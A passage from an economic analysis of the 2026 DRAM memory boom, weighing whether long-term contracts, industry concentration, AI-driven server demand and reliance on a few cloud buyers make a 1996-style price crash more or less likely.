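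The best argument that the change will last is the makers' long-term agreements. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Micron's management said the price floors in its agreements would keep its gross margin above the low 60s percent it reached in its best quarter of any earlier cycle. An analyst at the investment bank Stifel told clients that the historical maximum is now a minimum.

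A customer's price could still fall by almost 60% before reaching that floor. When Micron described the floor in June 2026, it had just reported a gross margin of 84.9%, so chips that sold for $100 cost it about $15 to make. At a 62% margin, the same chips would sell for about $40. Set pricing rules apply to only a little over a quarter of Micron's expected revenue through 2030, so most of its sales have less protection or none.

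Contracts gave memory makers little protection in 1996. Once spot prices dropped, some buyers insisted on reviewing prices every month instead of every quarter, and Dataquest heard of reviews every two weeks. Dataquest expected Japanese makers to lower the prices in many old contracts after their financial year ended in March. Micron's customers have now put up billions of dollars in deposits, which should make the new agreements harder to escape, but a maker that wants a customer's next order may still agree to renegotiate.

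Long-term agreements could also make prices outside them less stable. Suppose agreements cover half of the world's memory output and demand falls by 10%. If customers must still take all they agreed to buy, purchases outside the agreements fall by 20%. Sellers would have to cut prices there much further to sell the rest.

### Three makers instead of ten

In 1995 Samsung had 15.6% of DRAM revenue, NEC 10.9% and Hitachi 10.0%, and seven other companies had at least 4.9% each. With so many makers, a company that limited its expansion would mostly have lost market share to its rivals, so a market with fewer makers should be less likely to overbuild.

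The crash helped create today's concentrated industry. Fujitsu left the DRAM market in 1998, Hitachi and NEC merged their DRAM businesses in 1999, and Toshiba and Mitsubishi left in 2001 and 2002, according to Chuma and Hashimoto. But having three dominant makers hasn't ended the cycle. The research firm IC Insights reported in *DRAM on Track to Be Worst-Performing Market in 2016* (2016) that average DRAM prices rose by 48% in 2013 and 26% in 2014, and it expected a 16% fall in 2016. The price then more than doubled in a year, according to the firm's *Adversarial Relationship of the DRAM User and Producer Continues* (2017). Prices were falling again by late 2018, and the slump of 2022 and 2023 was worse.

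Market concentration may help memory makers get out of a glut sooner. In January 1997 Samsung raised spot prices just by announcing that it would cut production, although the three big Korean makers together supplied only 35% of the market. In 2023 the three largest makers supplied far more of the market, and prices reached bottom within about six months of Samsung's decision to join the other two in cutting production. A similar recovery is less certain next time because CXMT may keep expanding while the others cut back.

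### Continuing demand for AI

Memory prices could crash even if AI keeps growing quickly. In 1996, demand for memory rose, but manufacturers had increased supply even faster. The same could happen if cloud providers buy 20% more memory in a year when manufacturers produce 30% more.

Supply will probably take longer to catch up with demand than it did in the 1990s. In 1995 memory makers had new factories almost ready and could quickly get more bits from each wafer by improving their yields. In 2026 they are short of cleanrooms, so a glut is less likely in 2027, though one could still follow once the new buildings are ready.

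Large stocks could make the fall come sooner. In April 1996, Dataquest warned that computer companies were holding about 27 days' worth of chips, close to the most their finance departments would accept. In August 2026, phone brands held 12–14 weeks of memory, more than three times as much. The comparison is rough because Dataquest surveyed North American companies about all their chips. Still, buyers with stocks that large can use them in place of many new orders if they stop worrying about supply.

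### Dependence on a few buyers

The 1990s boom offers no evidence of what happens when a few companies account for so much of the demand. PCs used more DRAM than any other product then, but many companies made them, and their sales depended on millions of households and offices. The bank Jefferies, cited by Roytburg, estimated that servers accounted for 60–70% of memory demand in 2026, up from about 30% before the AI boom.

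Suppose the four largest cloud providers buy 40% of the world's memory, about the share implied by TrendForce's estimate of their spending. If they cut their orders by 25%, world demand would fall by 10%. At a price elasticity of −0.3, the price would have to drop by about 30% for other buyers to take up the surplus. A few companies could make such a cut within three months, long before memory makers could change their construction plans.

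The memory makers depend on a few buyers, but those buyers are rich, which is an advantage. The PC makers of 1996 had thin margins, while Microsoft and Alphabet can pay for memory they no longer need. But they can also afford to pay a penalty to leave an agreement if staying would mean paying several times the market price for years.

### Who profits from a missing chip

In 2021, carmakers couldn't sell a car that lacked a microcontroller worth a few dollars. They would have paid several times the usual price for the chip, but its maker would have needed years to build a new line and might have had few customers for it after the shortage. In 2026, carmakers that offer enough for DRAM can usually get it, because memory makers can sell it to them instead of to buyers who pay less. This helps explain why the pandemic shortage stopped car factories, while the 2026 shortage has mostly raised prices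 and reduced sales of cheap phones and PCs.

The companies that gained were different too. Toyota and General Motors made record profits in 2021 despite their lost production, partly because dealers with few cars to sell didn't have to offer discounts. In 2026 most of the gains have gone to the memory makers.

This shortage is more likely to end in a glut than the car chip shortage was, because high profits give memory makers both the money and a reason to build factories. Those profits could also make the glut last longer. In 1996 Micron warned investors that it might not have enough cash of its own for the $500 million it wanted to spend on expansion the next year. TechInsights expected the three leading makers to have about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, about 65% more than in the previous ten years combined. With that much money, they could survive a long slump and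 keep finishing new factories while prices fell.
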